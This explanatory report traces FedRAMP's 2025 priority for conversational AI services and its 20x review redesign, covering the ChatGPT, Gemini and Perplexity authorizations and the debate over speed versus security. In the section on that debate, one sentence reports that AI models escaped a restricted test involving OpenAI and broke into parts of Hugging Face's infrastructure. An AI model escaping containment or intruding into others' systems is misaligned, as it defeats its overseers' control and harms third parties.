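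A president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders, so Biden could hold GSA to a two-year term only while he was in office. A term set by Congress would have been harder to remove, because repealing a statute takes another statute. But the FedRAMP Authorization Act does not say how long any of GSA's priorities must last.

The Act still applied after the revocation, and so did OMB's 2024 memorandum, M-24-15, which told GSA to favor critical or emerging technologies. GSA could have reissued the framework under those authorities and kept favoring AI. Instead, AI companies had no priority for more than six months. They had to apply like any other provider or sell through a cloud company that already had an authorization.

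### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign of the review. A provider shows that it meets a list of security outcomes, called "Key Security Indicators", instead of submitting a long written security plan. As far as possible, it does this with automated checks of its running systems. For example, a company might run a script that finds every employee account without a second login step, where it would once have written a paragraph saying that all accounts have one. A third-party assessor examines whether the checks work, and FedRAMP reviews the evidence.

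A company using 20x does not need an agency sponsor, because FedRAMP authorizes the service directly through the program authorization that M-24-15 created. Finding a sponsor was the stage at which a new AI company was most likely to get stuck, and the 2024 framework did not change it.

GSA tested the redesign in phases, beginning with low-impact services. Twenty-six providers took part in Phase One, more than the JAB had processed in its last four years, according to FedRAMP (2025). The first four authorizations went to Flock Safety, Infusion Points, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta in July 2025 (FedRAMP, 2025). None of these companies was selling a general-purpose chatbot. By the end of September, FedRAMP had authorized 12 of the 26, according to its official timeline.

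The program was doing this with far fewer people. Its director, Pete Waterman, said its $22 million annual budget had been cut in half in January and its staff had shrunk from 80 to 28, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms*. He hoped to reach 43 in the next fiscal year but expected the difficulty of hiring to "affect our ability to deliver, full stop".

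### How the 2025 priority worked

On August 12, 2025, the Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council wrote to the FedRAMP Board and "urgently requested" priority for conversational AI, according to GSA. The Board voted electronically to recommend the priority, which took effect on August 18. Because GSA used its existing power under the Act to set priorities, the 2025 AI priority did not need an executive order and would not end if one were revoked, although GSA could still change the criteria.

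The priority covered services that give access to "conversational AI engines designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers". This was narrower than Biden's list, which also had coding tools and image generators. To qualify, a service had to meet all five of the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published:

- It had to offer features that large organizations expect, including single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of user accounts, access rights based on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
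- It had to keep customers' data separate and protected. Anything a model learned from training on a customer's data had to stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise.
- It needed demand from at least five of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, or a specific recommendation from the CIO Council.
- Agencies had to be able to buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of government-wide contracts with prices agreed in advance.
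- It had to be able to meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

The demand test allowed a company with no federal customers to qualify if the CIO Council recommended it, an option that the 2024 demand score had not given newcomers. It also involved more discretion, because FedRAMP published no scoring rule for the council's choice. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in September that the council was drawing up a "top-tier list" of the services agencies wanted most, and presented this as a way to spare companies from guessing. FedRAMP also dropped the limit of three services per capability.

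The two-month rule favored companies that had already done most of the engineering. It also makes the prioritized process look faster than it was, because FedRAMP started counting when a provider was nearly ready, and the published dates leave out the months of preparation before that.

A provider that met the criteria emailed Waterman directly. FedRAMP then offered help before submission, and FedRAMP and the Board offered help afterwards in persuading agencies to adopt the service. The provider could also submit its evidence at any time, which was a major advantage because the Phase One pilot closed to everyone else on August 19, one day after the priority began.

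GSA officials said the priority would carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan, a strategy published in July 2025, by getting AI tools to agencies quickly. They acknowledged that the "intense focus" on new authorizations would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects. Officials in 2024 had limited the number of AI services partly to avoid that kind of disruption, which GSA accepted in 2025 with about a third of the staff.

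### ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity

FedRAMP added OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise to its priority list on September 2, 2025. The CIO Council had recommended the service, and there was demand for it from more than five large agencies. OpenAI planned to complete a 20x Low authorization by early November, in line with the two-month rule.

The government then shut down from October 1 to November 12 because Congress had not passed funding. Some work continued, but every planned phase of 20x slipped by about three months, according to FedRAMP's *The Work Continues* (2025).

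Perplexity, whose search engine writes answers using its own and other companies' language models, was the next to receive priority. GSA (2025) announced this on November 19, along with a contract that let each agency use the product for 25 cents over 18 months. FedScoop's *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (2025) called the priority status "prioritized authorization", but Perplexity still had to pass the review to be authorized.

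By December 9 a third service had met the criteria, and Waterman told the Board that all three would probably finish in January. FedRAMP's announcement (2025) did not name the third service, but it was almost certainly Google's Gemini for Government. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) repeated the January target.

| Service | Received priority | Target for Low | Date of Low authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
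| ChatGPT Enterprise | September 2, 2025 | Early November 2025, later January 2026 | January 9, 2026 |
| Gemini for Government | Probably between November 19 and December 9, 2025 | January 2026 | January 21, 2026 |
| Perplexity Enterprise | By November 19, 2025 | January 2026 | February 1, 2026 |

The authorization dates come from the marketplace pages for ChatGPT, FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* and FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*. By those dates, ChatGPT took a little over four months and would have taken almost three even without the six-week shutdown. Perplexity took about two and a half months and missed the January target by a day.

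One news report conflicts with these dates. Fast Company's *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near approval to host AI directly* (2026) quotes an anonymous source who said on February 19 that the three companies were still "on the verge" of approval. The marketplace deserves more weight because it is the official record. FedRAMP may have published the listings some time after the dates they carry, which would explain the difference.

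A Low authorization did not let agencies do much. According to Google Cloud, Gemini's covers only publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity. Some agencies had already allowed public chatbots for such information in 2023, so they mainly gained a product with account controls and a reviewed security setup.

Google needed the priority least. According to Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*, Gemini for Government also holds an authorization at the high level through the traditional process, as part of Google's wider cloud platform. In August 2025, a Google spokesperson told FedScoop that the package's individual features were already authorized at that level, but the company was still working out its approach for the package as a whole.

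On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform, almost eight months after ChatGPT received priority. Moderate is the most widely used FedRAMP level. The government version still lacks some commercial features. In the browser, it supports only ordinary chat, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*.

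### How much the priority added to 20x

Most of the speed came from changes that were not specific to AI. FedRAMP authorized its first four 20x services before the AI priority existed. At the moderate level, services without the priority finished first. Confluent, Meridian and Paramify, which sell data, training and compliance software, received pilot authorizations on March 6, 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI announced its own.

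The traditional process had also become faster. GSA (2025) reported in summer 2025 that authorization time had fallen to about five weeks, and credited 20x. But FedRAMP had by then completed 114 authorizations that fiscal year, only four of them through 20x, so the figure mostly reflects its work on the old backlog. An AI company with an agency sponsor and a finished security package would have benefited from the faster process without any priority.

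The AI priority gave companies admission to 20x and staff time. After August 19, 2025, 20x was not open to every new company. FedRAMP (2026) states that it restricted the moderate pilot to companies that had passed Phase One, AI services with priority, and tools it considered critical, such as compliance software. Coalfire's *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open* (2026) reported that the moderate and low levels did not open to everyone until August 31, 2026. Perplexity received priority three months after the Phase One deadline. Without it, the company would probably have had to find a sponsor or wait until that summer, so the priority saved it about half a year.

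OpenAI's saving is harder to estimate. The company might have met the August deadline if it had needed to, as 26 others did. In that case, the main benefit was the attention of FedRAMP's staff, who planned to meet with agencies to explain the evidence for the three AI services while the providers answered questions. FedRAMP also said it would act as the services' third-party assessor, a role it had never taken before. This probably spared the providers the cost of an outside firm.

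### Where things stood in late 2026

When FedRAMP adopted the term "certification" in May 2026, it also replaced the impact levels with classes. Class B corresponds to the old low level, Class C to moderate and Class D to high. Class A is a new entry level that partly replaces the "FedRAMP Ready" label. A company can start there and move up as agencies show interest, and FedRAMP (2026) said recent readiness reports could count toward Class A. The full rules came out in June.

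Perplexity became the first company to earn a Class C certification under those rules. Its listing shows the certification from October 28, 2026, and three agency authorizations, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). A private firm, 360 Advanced, did the assessment. ChatGPT had reached the equivalent level six months earlier, but under the pilot's rules.

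Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gave the following counts for 20x in early November:

| Class | Certified services | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Full |
| B | 12, including Gemini for Government | Pilot |
| C | About 14, including ChatGPT | Pilot |
| C | 1 (Perplexity) | Full |
| D | 0 | None yet |

These 34 or so services are a small part of FedRAMP. In July 2026 the program emailed providers to test their security contacts. It received responses for 652 services and failed another 10 (FedRAMP, 2026), which suggests a total of roughly 660, up from a little more than 350 at the start of fiscal 2025. Most of that growth must therefore have come through the traditional process.

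Nearly 100 more products had begun 20x certification by November, including one from Anthropic, which FedRAMP still listed as "Not yet certified" later that month. According to Anthropic, agencies could already get its Claude models in an environment certified at the high level, through Claude for Government or Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Like Google, Anthropic could reach federal customers without 20x.

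The marketplace lists few agencies as users of the first three AI services, with one agency authorization for ChatGPT and two for Gemini. Will reported that FedRAMP says agencies use the pilot products widely but acknowledges that it lacks the data to show this in the marketplace.

FedRAMP does not seem to have formally ended the AI priority. Its website log, which runs to December 3, 2026, has no entry withdrawing the criteria. But the log also has no entry for a prioritized service after ChatGPT, and there is no public sign that any company has joined the first three since December 2025. The priority's most useful feature, entry to a closed pilot, has had little value since FedRAMP opened 20x to everyone, because a new AI company can now apply without the priority.

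### The dispute over speed and security

The case against the faster review is that FedRAMP now asks for less written explanation and has fewer people to examine what it receives. An automated check can pass while testing the wrong thing, and a hurried reviewer may not notice. FedRAMP's own account of the moderate pilot offers some support for this concern. In it, FedRAMP acknowledges that assessors were unclear about how deeply or broadly to test, so two assessors could have examined similar products with different thoroughness.

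FedRAMP's handling of the first AI services also posed a conflict of interest. It planned to help the providers prepare, test their products in place of an outside firm, decide whether they passed, and then encourage agencies to adopt them. Officials had publicly promised results by January. FedRAMP therefore had reasons to find the products good enough. The usual arrangement has a conflict of interest too, since the provider pays the assessor, but FedRAMP reviews the assessor's work.

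Waterman argues that "security and speed can coexist". He thinks the old paperwork took time without showing whether a system was secure on a given day. FedRAMP's review of the moderate pilot credits the new method with freeing security teams from "checkbox compliance". OpenAI, which had just passed a review and so is hardly a neutral judge of it, likewise said that it had not had to choose between speed and rigor.

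The 2026 rules support Waterman's argument. A Class C provider must repeatedly check each security indicator with at least two automated methods, and from January 2027 an independent assessor must review every indicator at least once a year. Providers must also fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly. When some companies objected that they could not do so within days, Waterman replied that such companies should not sell to the government, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). His remarks followed an incident in which AI models escaped a restricted test involving OpenAI and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The companies' objections suggest that the review has not simply become easier.

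That defense is stronger for Perplexity's new certification than for the January and February authorizations. The AI services had to meet the requirements of Phase One, which FedRAMP describes as a "proof of concept" that looked only at the security indicators. Those authorizations were at the Low level, which limited the risk. ChatGPT's Moderate authorization covers more sensitive data, and in November 2026 it was still a pilot certification, granted before the stricter rules existed.
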